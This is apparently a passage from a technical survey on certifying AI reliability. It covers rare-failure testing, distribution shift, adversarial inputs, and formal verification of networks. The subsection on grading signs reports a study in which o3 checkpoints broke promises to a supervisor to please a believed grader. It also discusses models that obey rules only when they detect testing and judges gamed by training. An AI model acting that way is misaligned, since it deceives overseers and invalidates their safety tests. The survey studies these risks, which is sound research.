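The pretrained model's four billion parameters add nothing to the penalty, but the bound is valid only if that model is independent of the prompts used in the bound. The general-knowledge task includes public collections such as MMLU, which predates Qwen3.5 by years. If the pretraining data contained some of these questions, the model's score on them may overstate its accuracy on new ones, and the theorem would not account for the difference.

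The improvement that carries over to new prompts may not be better reasoning. On Text-to-SQL, the pretrained model scored 0.04 under the training reward, while the student scored 0.64, with a guarantee of 0.56. The task requires a strict answer format, and learning that format may explain part of the gain. Mathematics and general knowledge also share an answer format, and training on mathematics raised the guaranteed accuracy on general knowledge 25.9 points above the pretrained model's.

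The guarantees for transfer between tasks use labeled prompts from the new task, so the description length drops out. With $m'$ prompts and $n'$ answers to each, the penalty for a score between 0 and 1 is

$$\Big(1+\frac1{\sqrt{n'}}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2m'}},$$

or 2.4 points for 4,096 prompts with 64 answers each. The model then needs no compression, so the guarantee could cover the teacher directly.

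The same shortcut was available for the original tasks. Each training run used 200 batches of 64 prompts, or 12,800 in all, less than 3% of the mathematics prompts. Most of the remaining prompts were not used in training, and testing on 4,096 of them would have given a guarantee within 2.4 points of the measured accuracy, compared with 10.9 for the compression bound. The compression bound is therefore more useful as an explanation than as a certificate. It shows that less than a kilobyte of changes to a pretrained model accounts for most of what reinforcement learning added on these tasks.

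### Scoring broken rules instead of wrong answers

The reward in the theorem can differ from the reward used in training. A developer could train a model to write programs and then apply the theorem to a rule, such as never deleting files outside a given folder. The same proof would hold with a reward of 1 if the model followed the rule and 0 if it broke it.

The same penalty would be much less acceptable, though. A guarantee of 60% accuracy is informative if the pretrained model solves 20% of the problems. But a pretrained model may already follow the rule on 99% of ordinary prompts, and a penalty of 6 to 11 points would hide any improvement. The small-kl inequality would give a tighter bound if violations were rare. With no violations on the training prompts, the upper bound on the violation rate would be about 0.2% to 1.2%, depending on which description length from the table is used.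 A test on 4,096 held-out prompts with no violations would give an upper bound of 0.07%.

The guarantee would also depend on the program that detects violations. A program can check whether a model deleted a file, but nobody has a comparable test for whether an answer is manipulative. If another language model judges the answers, the theorem bounds only how often that judge reports a violation. Training against the judge could teach the model to break the rule in ways the judge misses, so the certified rate would fall while the true rate rose.

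A useless model can easily achieve a low violation rate. A model that refuses every request never deletes a file, and it can be specified with a very short description. The developer would therefore need a second guarantee that the model succeeds at its task. Because the theorem holds for all updates at once, the developer can add this guarantee by dividing $\delta$ equally between the two scores, which adds only $\log 2$ to the terms under the square root. Getting the same compressed update to do well on both scores is harder.

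## Rare failures and changed inputs: what a bound on average error leaves out

A test on 4,096 prompts with no violations limits the rate at which a model breaks a rule to 0.07%. If the model answers a billion prompts a day, that still allows about 700,000 daily violations. Ruling out rarer failures takes more data. The guarantee also holds only while prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and a change of distribution can do more damage when failures are rare.

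### How many trials a rare failure takes

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on each use, independently of the other uses. It gets through $n$ trials without failing with probability $(1-p)^n$. To conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$, a tester needs enough clean trials to bring this probability down to 0.05:

$$n\ge\frac{\log 20}{-\log(1-p)}\approx\frac3p.$$

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million independent trials without a failure. Raising the confidence to 99.9999% increases this to only 13.8 million, but each tenfold reduction in the failure rate takes ten times as many trials.

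Allowing one failure raises the required number of trials to about $4.7/p$, and the tester must choose that plan before starting. A tester who plans three million trials and extends the test to 4.7 million only after seeing a failure has about 92% confidence instead of 95%. Repairing the system produces a different system, so the count of clean trials starts again. The test also rejects many good systems. A system whose true failure rate is half the limit completes three million trials without a failure only 22% of the time.

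Bounds computed from training data need more examples, because even with no training errors, the small-kl bound is about the sum of the KL divergence and a logarithmic term, divided by $n$. The table gives the number of trials or training examples needed at 95% confidence.

| Method | Below 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test, no failures | 3,000 | 3 million | 3 billion |
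| Held-out test, one failure | 4,700 | 4.7 million | 4.7 billion |
| PAC-Bayes, 10 nats, no failures | 19,000 | 22 million | 26 billion |
| PAC-Bayes, 5,000 nats, no failures | 5 million | 5 billion | 5 trillion |
| Held-out test, square-root formula | 1.5 million | 1.5 trillion | 1.5 quintillion |

Dziugaite and Roy's best MNIST certificate had a KL divergence of just over 5,000 nats. Certifying an error rate of one in a million at that divergence would take about 90,000 times as many images as they had, all classified correctly. For the shortest update that Zhu and colleagues certified, at about 2,400 nats, the same error rate would require 2.4 billion prompts without a failure, nearly 5,000 times as many as they had. The last row shows that the square-root formula is useless for rare failures, even on held-out data.

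A failure rate of one in a million may still be too high, because a system with that rate has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a million uses. If a single failure would be a catastrophe, the tester has to limit the chance of any failure over the whole deployment. Showing with 95% confidence that this chance is below 5% takes about 58 trials without a failure for every use in the deployment.

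### The same limit in aircraft software

Reliability engineers ran into this problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993), considers a flight computer that may fail with a probability of at most $10^{-9}$ on a ten-hour flight. A computer that just meets this requirement runs on average for 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average. Such a strict requirement is reasonable for aircraft. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation that $10^{-9}$ failures per hour leaves about a 10% chance of at least one failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

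The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars, as Kalra and Paddock pointed out in 2016. Human drivers in the United States cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, so showing that a self-driving car is no more dangerous takes about 300 million miles without a death.

Fixing each bug and extrapolating the improvement still requires waiting for rare bugs to appear. Butler and Finelli tried extrapolating this way for a program whose failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the rate kept falling at the same exponential pace, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 repairs, but testers could expect to wait 340,000 years for the 23rd bug to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves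 the program less. In their data from a command and control system, making the average time between failures 3.6 times longer took nearly 12 times as much total testing.

Language models are easier to test than flight computers in one respect, because a developer can run thousands of copies in parallel and much faster than real time. A company whose models answer billions of queries a day can easily generate three million short answers. One copy would need 340 years to run three million hour-long agent tasks, but a thousand copies could finish them in about four months.

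A person or a program also has to judge the results. At one minute per answer, three million answers would take a person about 25 working years. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, their look back after 20 years, that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, but that doubts about the test equipment and the program that judges each result then limit confidence. An automatic judge that misses a tenth of all failures does little harm if it misses them at random, but if it misses every failure of one dangerous kind, a run with no recorded failures is no evidence about that kind, however long the run.

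### Prior evidence, stress tests and redundancy

The $3/p$ rule treats the system as a black box with no history. Engineers usually know more than that, and Littlewood and Strigini worked out how much it helps. They describe someone's uncertainty about the failure rate by a gamma distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another $t$ hours is

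$$\left(\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}\right)^a.$$

They take $a=1$ and $b=0$ for someone who starts with no relevant knowledge. With these values, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours and a 0.1% chance of surviving the next million. Prior knowledge enters through $b$, which acts like earlier hours of failure-free running. To reach a 50% chance of surviving a million hours after a test of only 1,000, $b$ has to be 999,000, so nearly all the confidence has to come from knowledge held before the test.

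A developer's good record could in principle supply it. But if a method has produced $n$ successful systems out of $n$, and we know nothing else, the probability that the next one succeeds is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes in a row, the next system still has a one in 12 chance of falling short. The formula also applies only if the new system is like the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini know of no good measure of similarity for software, and a new language model usually differs from its predecessor in size, data and training method.

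In 2011 they added that evidence of careful development may support a different claim, that the software has no faults of the relevant kind. Someone who is 99% sure of this can put the chance of any failure at 1% or less, however many times people use the system. Testing alone can't justify such a claim, but a proof might.

Stress testing works well for bridges because strain varies smoothly with load, so a bridge that holds twice its normal load is very unlikely to collapse under the normal one. Software fails on particular combinations of inputs, and there is usually no quantity like load to increase. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to search for prompts that make it fail. This often finds failures, but finding none is weak evidence that none exist, because models trained to withstand one search method often remain vulnerable to another.

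Redundancy looks more promising. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails on one run in a million, and the system acts on the majority's answer. If the versions fail independently, two or more fail together on only about three runs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli calculate that, at one run per second, this gives a failure probability of about $10^{-8}$ per hour, although nobody has tested any version to a failure rate below one in a million. Without independence, the probability could be as high as about 1% per hour.

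Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in an experiment that both papers cite. They ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this partly to some inputs being harder than others for everybody. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a random tenth of those and on nothing else. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. Two given versions would fail together on one input in a million if their failures were independent, but here they do so on one in 10,000.

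The same problem arises when one language model monitors another, particularly if both learned from similar text. Measuring how often both fail at once takes as many trials as testing the combined system directly, so redundancy can make a system safer without making a very low failure rate easier to demonstrate.

British guidelines for nuclear power plants avoided the problem by never relying on such rates. According to Littlewood and Strigini, they told designers to assume that safety-critical software fails at least once in every 10,000 times the plant needs it, and to use separate safety mechanisms to provide any further reliability required. Certifying a rate of one in 10,000 takes only 30,000 trials without a failure.

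### Estimates below the sampling limit

A tester who looks inside the model, or chooses inputs strategically, may estimate a failure rate too low for random sampling to measure. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried this on language models with one, two and four layers. They defined eight distributions of random text and asked how often the model would rank a given token as the most likely next token. They ran more than four billion random inputs per distribution to find the true probabilities, and picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They allowed the estimation methods only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for most of these tokens to be the top prediction even once.

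Their most accurate methods used *importance sampling*. Instead of drawing inputs from the real distribution $D$, one draws them from another distribution $G$ under which the rare output is common, and corrects for the difference by weighting each case:

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[\text{failure}]=\mathbb E_{x\sim G}\Big[\frac{D(x)}{G(x)}\,\mathbf 1[\text{failure}]\Big].$$

If every failing input is 10,000 times as likely under $G$, a failure rate of one in a million becomes one in 100, and a few thousand samples give a good estimate. Wu and Hilton found suitable distributions by using the model's gradients to see which tokens made the target output more likely.

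The estimate is correct on average, but it isn't guaranteed to be accurate on any one run. If $G$ almost never produces one kind of failing input, the estimate will nearly always be too low, and nothing in the sample will show it. A proved upper limit would have to allow for every kind of failure that $G$ might rarely produce. For a model treated as a black box, that again requires roughly $3/p$ samples.

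Wu and Hilton's other approach splits the model's final internal activations into two uncorrelated parts and combines the first part from one sample with the second part from another, so the 65,536 samples yield over four billion artificial ones. It doesn't require finding a failing input, but it assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. The method did worse than importance sampling but better than a simple Gaussian fit, which barely improved on guessing a constant. Wu and Hilton remain interested in it because searching for failures is sometimes hopeless. For example, nobody can find an input that makes the cryptographic function SHA-256 produce a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating outputs as random.

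Several of these methods often returned estimates of exactly zero. Wu and Hilton adjusted the outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, but Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know those probabilities in practice. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method reaches a rare event in stages. If each stage keeps a tenth of the activations left by the previous one, six stages reach an event with a probability of one in a million.

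Their estimates centered more closely on the truth than those of the recombination method, but they were more scattered from token to token, and some were far too low. When underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, the staged method did better on two of the three models and roughly tied on the other. When underestimates counted much more, as they would in a check for catastrophic failures, the recombination method did better because it tended to overestimate.

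These experiments all concern a single output token, but real failures usually involve whole answers or sequences of actions. Parulekar and Liu describe 2026 work by Angell and colleagues that estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. The method samples answers from versions of the model that have been pushed toward unsafe behavior and then reweights them, so it needs far fewer samples than ordinary testing.

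### Forecasting from the worst prompts seen so far

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. A prompt that has produced only safe answers may still have a small probability of producing a harmful one. They call this probability the prompt's *elicitation probability* and measure it either by repeated sampling or from the probabilities the model assigns to a particular harmful text. They then examine how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of prompts.

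Suppose one prompt in $n$ elicits a failure with probability above $Q(n)$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that $-\log Q(n)$ should fall as a power of $n$ once $n$ is large, which makes it a straight line on log-log axes. For example, if $Q$ is $10^{-6}$ for 100 prompts and $10^{-4}$ for 1,000, then $-\log_{10} Q$ has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. At the same rate, it would be about 2.7 for 10,000 prompts and 1.8 for 100,000, so the worst of 100,000 prompts should elicit the failure nearly 2% of the time. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest values in the test.

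One experiment used only 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how likely the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would be to draw specific instructions for making dangerous substances from several Claude models. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50, so some of the other forecasts were far off. About a third of all the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

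A developer could use such forecasts as a warning that a failure is likely to appear after release. They are less useful as evidence of safety because the smooth pattern is an assumption about prompts nobody has tried. If a model misbehaves only when it sees a certain phrase, and no test prompt resembles that phrase, the ten highest values contain no information about it. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude and assumed that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

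### When the distribution changes

All the guarantees so far make this assumption too. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that a program's reliability is really its reliability in a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to predict it in one environment from tests in another. There is a simple theorem for the case where the two environments are not too different. Let $D$ be the old distribution of inputs and correct answers and $D'$ the new one. If no example is more than $B$ times as likely under $D'$ as under $D$, then

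$$R_{D'}(h)=\mathbb E_{z\sim D}\Big[\frac{D'(z)}{D(z)}\,\ell(h,z)\Big]\le B\,R_D(h),$$

where $\ell(h,z)$ is the loss on example $z$. This is the identity behind importance sampling, with the weight replaced by its largest value.

Suppose a company has certified that a model's error rate on customers' questions is at most 1%, and one question in 1,000 is about medicines. A pharmacy then adopts the model, and 5% of its customers' questions are about medicines, while the questions within each topic stay the same. Questions about medicines have become 50 times as common and no other question has become more common, so $B=50$ and the bound on the error rate rises from 1% to 50%.

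This is too pessimistic. Only 0.1% of the original questions were medical, so medical questions can account for at most a tenth of the certified errors. Even if the model gets every medical question wrong, its error rate at the pharmacy is at most 5.9%.

For rare failures, the full factor of 50 can apply. If the certified failure rate is one in a million, all the failures could be on medical questions, and the rate at the pharmacy would be one in 20,000. Guaranteeing a rate below one in a million at the pharmacy would require certifying one in 50 million on the original questions, which takes 150 million trials without a failure. Testing on the pharmacy's own questions would take only three million, just as Zhu and colleagues used labeled prompts from each new task.

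The theorem is also hard to apply because nobody can compute $B$ for ordinary text. Sampling from both distributions is not enough to find it, since the largest ratio may occur at an input that neither sample contains. If the new users ask something that could not have come up before, $B$ is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing.

### Inputs chosen by an adversary

An attacker who has found one input that makes the model fail can send it every time. The new distribution then puts all its probability on that input, and $B$ is one divided by the input's original probability. If the input is 20 tokens long and each token had about a 1 in 20 chance of following the text before it, its original probability was about $10^{-26}$. Any certified failure rate above $10^{-26}$ is compatible with the model failing on this input every time, and certifying a lower rate by testing would take more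 than $10^{26}$ trials.

A bound on the average offers some protection against an attacker who only draws prompts at random from the original distribution. Such an attacker needs about a million attempts, on average, to find a failure that occurs once in a million prompts. Real attackers use gradients, other language models and each other's discoveries, and they change their methods when the model changes. Testing on a collection of known attacks gives a valid bound for attacks drawn from that collection, but a new attacker may use a different kind of attack.

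A guarantee has to cover every input in some set to rule out such attacks, as robustness proofs around single inputs do. Such proofs could also reduce the testing needed for rare failures. *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (Walker and Lomuscio, 2024) develops this idea for generalization bounds. If a proof rules out failures on a region that contains 99% of the probability, only the remaining 1% needs testing. Of the three million random inputs needed to bound the failure rate at one in a million, only about 30,000 would then have to be checked. Walker and Lomuscio assume that the probability of the proved region is known. For small neighborhoods around individual photographs or sentences, it is probably close to zero. Even if the region covers all inputs, their formula shrinks the margin only by a factor of 1.4, which they attribute to the inequality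 they used.

### Models that respond to signs of grading

The distribution can also change in a way that affects the model's behavior but the tester overlooks. A model trained by reinforcement learning may learn to do what its developers want or whatever it believes its automatic grader rewards. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to tell them apart.

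Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented articles and textbooks. One copy's texts described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who want honesty. The other copy's texts swapped these preferences. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task.

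The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports that a version from late in the run broke its promise 87% of the time if the texts had described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% if they had described one that rewards honesty. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. In separate coding tests, the models sided with the grader against users or company leaders more often as training went on, while their choices between two parties other than the grader changed much less.

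These numbers come from artificial scenarios and from models that had not yet had safety training, so they are not estimates of how often a released model breaks promises. Both copies of the early version broke fewer promises after reading the invented texts than before, perhaps because the texts drew attention to honesty. The difference between the copies is better evidence than either rate alone, and it is very large for the late version.

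The experiment does not contradict any of the theorems. A model with fixed weights gives the same response probabilities for the same input, whether or not anyone is grading it. Its beliefs about grading can invalidate a certificate only if test inputs differ from real ones in a way the model can detect. Small clues can be enough. Højmark and colleagues asked a late version of the model for a random odd number. The prompt also contained a stray block of data about a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answered 4.

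Suppose a model follows a rule when the input contains a sign that it is being graded, and breaks the rule otherwise. If every test input contains such a sign, the model will pass any number of tests, and the certificate will be correct for the distribution of test inputs. In real use, where the signs are missing, the model may break the rule every time. Holding out part of the test data does not help, because the held-out inputs contain the same signs. The usual assumption that test inputs resemble real ones therefore has to cover every feature the model might use to tell them apart, including features unrelated to the task.

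The most direct remedy is to test on inputs recorded from real use, as Jones and colleagues suggest for their forecasts. This works for single prompts, which a tester can replay exactly. Testing an agent that sends emails or changes files is harder, because each action affects what the agent sees next, and a safe test has to simulate the consequences. A certificate for the agent then depends on the simulation containing nothing that would reveal to the agent that it is in a simulation.

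## Proving properties directly from the weights

A certificate computed from samples covers only inputs that resemble the samples. *Verification* uses no samples. Given a network's weights, a set of inputs and a forbidden output, a verifier tries to prove that no input in the set produces that output, or to find one that does. For an image classifier, the set usually contains every image that differs from a given photograph by at most $\varepsilon$ in each color value. A 32 × 32 photograph has 3,072 color values, so with $\varepsilon=2/255$ there are about $10^{2147}$ such images, far too many to test one by one.

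A property proved directly from the weights holds for every input in a specified set, not just on average, so it holds even if an attacker picks the input from that set. The proof needs no assumption about the distribution of inputs, and it applies to the deployed network itself, with no added noise or compression. But it guarantees nothing about inputs outside the set, and someone has to write down the set and the forbidden output in advance.

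### Intervals through a small network

The simplest method, *interval propagation*, works through the network layer by layer and computes a lower and an upper limit for every unit. Consider a network with two inputs between −1 and 1, two hidden units and one output:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\qquad y=h_1+h_2.$$

Suppose outputs above 2.5 are forbidden. The sum and the difference of the inputs both lie between −2 and 2. The function $\max(0,a)$, known as ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, so each hidden unit lies between 0 and 2, and the output lies between 0 and 4. This range does not rule out an output above 2.5, even though the true maximum is 2. The range is too wide because interval propagation bounds each hidden unit separately and then adds the two maximums. The units cannot both reach 2 at once, since $h_1$ reaches 2 only when both inputs are 1, and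 then $h_2$ is 0.

The error compounds with depth. For example, a layer might output the sum and the difference of its two inputs, each divided by $\sqrt2$, plus a constant large enough that ReLU changes nothing. Two such layers in a row return the original inputs plus a constant. But each layer makes the intervals $\sqrt2$ times wider, so their width doubles every two layers while the true ranges keep the same width. If each input may change by 1/255 of its full range in either direction, its interval is as wide as the full range after 14 layers, which makes the bound useless.

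### Linear relaxation and branch-and-bound

*Linear relaxation* avoids much of this error by bounding each unit with a linear function of the inputs instead of a number. ReLU is not linear, but over an interval from $l<0$ to $u>0$ it lies between two straight lines:

$$\alpha a\;\le\;\max(0,a)\;\le\;\frac{u\,(a-l)}{u-l},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

In the small network, $l=-2$ and $u=2$, so each hidden unit is at most $a/2+1$, where $a$ is the sum or the difference of the inputs. Adding the two limits gives

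$$y\le\frac{x_1+x_2}2+1+\frac{x_1-x_2}2+1=x_1+2\le3.$$

The two $x_2$ terms cancel, which interval propagation could not account for. In the deep example, where ReLU changes nothing, linear relaxation gives the exact ranges at any depth. Here it lowers the limit from 4 to 3, which is still above 2.5.

*Branch-and-bound* closes the remaining gap by splitting the problem into cases. If $x_1+x_2$ is negative, then $h_1=0$ and the linear limit on the output is 2, so this case is finished. If $x_1+x_2$ is positive, then $h_1=x_1+x_2$ exactly, but the limit is still 3, so this case needs another split. The output is $2x_1$ if $x_1-x_2$ is also positive, and $x_1+x_2$ otherwise. Neither can exceed 2, which completes the proof.

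A verifier that keeps splitting will eventually find either a proof or a counterexample, but each split can double the number of cases. It needs fewer splits when the linear bounds are tighter. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, tightens the bounds by adjusting the slopes $\alpha$ with gradient ascent and by including the conditions from each split. It won the 2026 round of the annual competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

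### Why verification is hard in the worst case

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A fast algorithm for verifying every network would therefore also give us a fast way to solve thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. One such problem is deciding whether a logical formula such as "($p$ or not $q$ or $r$) and (not $p$ or $q$ or $s$)" can be true. A verifier could decide this if someone rewrote the formula as a network with one input between 0 (false) and 1 (true) for each variable.

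For each clause, a hidden unit computes $\max(0,1-s)$, where $s$ is the sum of the three terms and "not $q$" counts as $1-q$. If the inputs are all 0 or 1, this unit is 0 when the clause is true and 1 when it is false. Two more units per variable compute $x-\max(0,2x-1)$, which is positive unless $x$ is exactly 0 or 1. The formula is satisfiable if and only if some input makes all these quantities zero, so finding such an input, or proving there is none, determines whether the formula can be true.

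The theorem concerns the hardest networks of each size and does not show that a particular network is hard to verify. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built from such formulas, with up to 100 variables each, and four tools solved all of them. (Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under cryptographic assumptions, a developer can plant behaviors in some kinds of networks that no efficient inspection can find.)

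### What current tools can verify

Eleven teams entered 13 tools in the 2026 competition. Each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit, and most tools ran on a rented machine with one GPU. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for an incorrect one. In the main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The table shows its results on some of the problem sets.

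| Task | Parameters | Average time limit | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 2 minutes | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
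| ImageNet photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks show how much the tools have improved. Each has 300 hidden units, which allow up to $2^{300}$ combinations of cases. Verifying the original properties used to take anywhere from seconds to days, and some attempts never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 problems within the time limit, and α,β-CROWN needs about two seconds for many of them.

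A network's parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard its properties are to prove. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, by far the largest network in the table, though these cover changes ranging from a single pixel to every pixel. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, whose weights are mostly restricted to +1 and −1. Selection also affects the results for small photographs, because the designers left out images that a basic form of linear relaxation could already verify.

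The sentence classifiers are the most relevant to chatbots. One detects when users ask whether they are talking to a machine, and the other detects medical queries. For each sentence, the designers generated variants with the same meaning, converted them into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box containing them. The network had to give the same answer everywhere in the box, and in 61% of cases it did not. But most points in such a box may not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample may not be something a user could type. A new paraphrase could also fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

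Verifiers are programs, so they can have bugs. Judges marked as incorrect one answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Vibecheck, which came second, made no errors and solved 3,108 problems, although its developers had built it in two months with an AI coding agent. Many verification algorithms also assume exact arithmetic, while real networks round their numbers, so a property can hold in exact arithmetic but fail on a computer if the margin is tiny. A long-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is to require tools to output proofs that others can check.

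### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind language models, are harder to verify because their attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input. If $q$ and $k$ each lie between −1 and 1, two linear upper limits on their product are

$$qk\le q-k+1\qquad\text{and}\qquad qk\le k-q+1.$$

At $q=1$ and $k=-1$, the true product is −1. The second limit is exact there, but the first allows 3. At $q=-1$ and $k=1$, the first is exact and the second allows 3. Earlier work always used the same limit. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) takes a weighted average of the two for each product and tunes the averaging weights by gradient descent.

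They tested this on models with one to six layers that judge whether a review is positive, and on TinyBERT, a small language model with four layers. The proofs allow one word's numerical representation to change by a limited amount while the rest of the sentence stays fixed. For the six-layer models, the method could verify changes up to 3.6 times as large as the earlier method. But finding the largest verifiable change took up to 16 minutes on average, compared with 11 seconds for the earlier method. Liu and colleagues say transformer verification is still at a very early stage.

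The competition results support this. Its two vision transformers have only about 70,000 parameters and two or three layers, and the designers simplified them to make verification easier. Within 100 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN proved that a change of 1/255 per color value could not alter the label for 123 of 200 images. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, but that result deserves caution because the designers had removed nearly all images with known counterexamples, which makes false proofs hard to detect. Judges also marked ten of ACT's answers to other problems as incorrect.

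*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests models up to the size of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. For GPT-2, it checks whether small changes to the input can alter the most likely next token. With changes limited to a radius of 0.002, 40% of 50 samples passed. This is well-tested evidence rather than proof, because the method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor chosen through testing. The researchers set the factor at 2 because they still found false certificates at 1.5.

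Memory is another obstacle, because standard implementations keep all the weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds on a single GPU. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) spreads them over several GPUs with techniques used to train large models. This lets larger networks fit in memory but does not tighten the bounds.

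### Training networks that are easy to verify

Developers can also make verification easier by changing the network. An interval grows from one layer to the next by a factor that depends on the sum of the absolute weights going into each unit. That sum is $\sqrt2$ in the deep example above, which is why the intervals kept growing. *Certified training* discourages such weights by including the interval bounds in the training loss:

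$$(1-\kappa)\,L_{\text{attack}}+\kappa\,L_{\text{interval}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{attack}}$ is the loss on the most damaging image that a quick search can find near the training image, and $L_{\text{interval}}$ is the worst loss that the interval bounds allow. $L_{\text{attack}}$ usually underestimates the true worst-case loss and $L_{\text{interval}}$ usually overestimates it, and $\kappa$ sets the balance between them. The 2026 competition used six networks trained with a loss of this kind. The table gives results for four of them on 10,000 test images each. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved, within 1,000 seconds, that no allowed change to the image alters the classification.

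| Data set and network | Allowed change | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wider network | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, wider network | 1/255 | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

These guarantees greatly reduce accuracy. The ordinary ResNet-18 that Bazinet and colleagues certified through a surrogate misclassified 5.8% of CIFAR-10 test images. The networks in this section misclassify about 15% or 16% if they must withstand changes of 2/255, and 43% if they must withstand changes of 8/255, which are still hard for a person to notice.

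Computation limits verification even for networks trained this way. If timeouts are counted as possible successes, the wider CIFAR-10 network could be robust on up to 74.6% of the images, compared with 72.6% for the narrower one. The wider network may therefore be more robust, although its certified accuracy is almost six points lower. Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 attempts timed out, using more than 800 hours of computation.

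### Randomized smoothing

*Randomized smoothing*, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in 2019, scales to large networks because it does not analyze the weights at all. It replaces a classifier $h$ with a new one, $g$, that adds random noise to the input many times and returns the most frequent answer:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_y\;\Pr\big[h(x+\eta)=y\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

Suppose $h$ gives the most frequent answer with probability $p>1/2$. Moving the input by a distance $r$ shifts the cloud of noisy copies by the same distance, but for small $r$ the old and new clouds largely overlap, so the probability can't fall far. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the inputs with the winning answer from the rest, and the probability falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This stays above one half as long as

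$$r<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, the answer cannot change within a distance of 1.16, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes in color values scaled from 0 to 1. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 moves it by 0.43, well within the limit. But the same change to an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values moves it by 3.0, so certifying it would require much more noise, and the network would have to recognize much noisier images.

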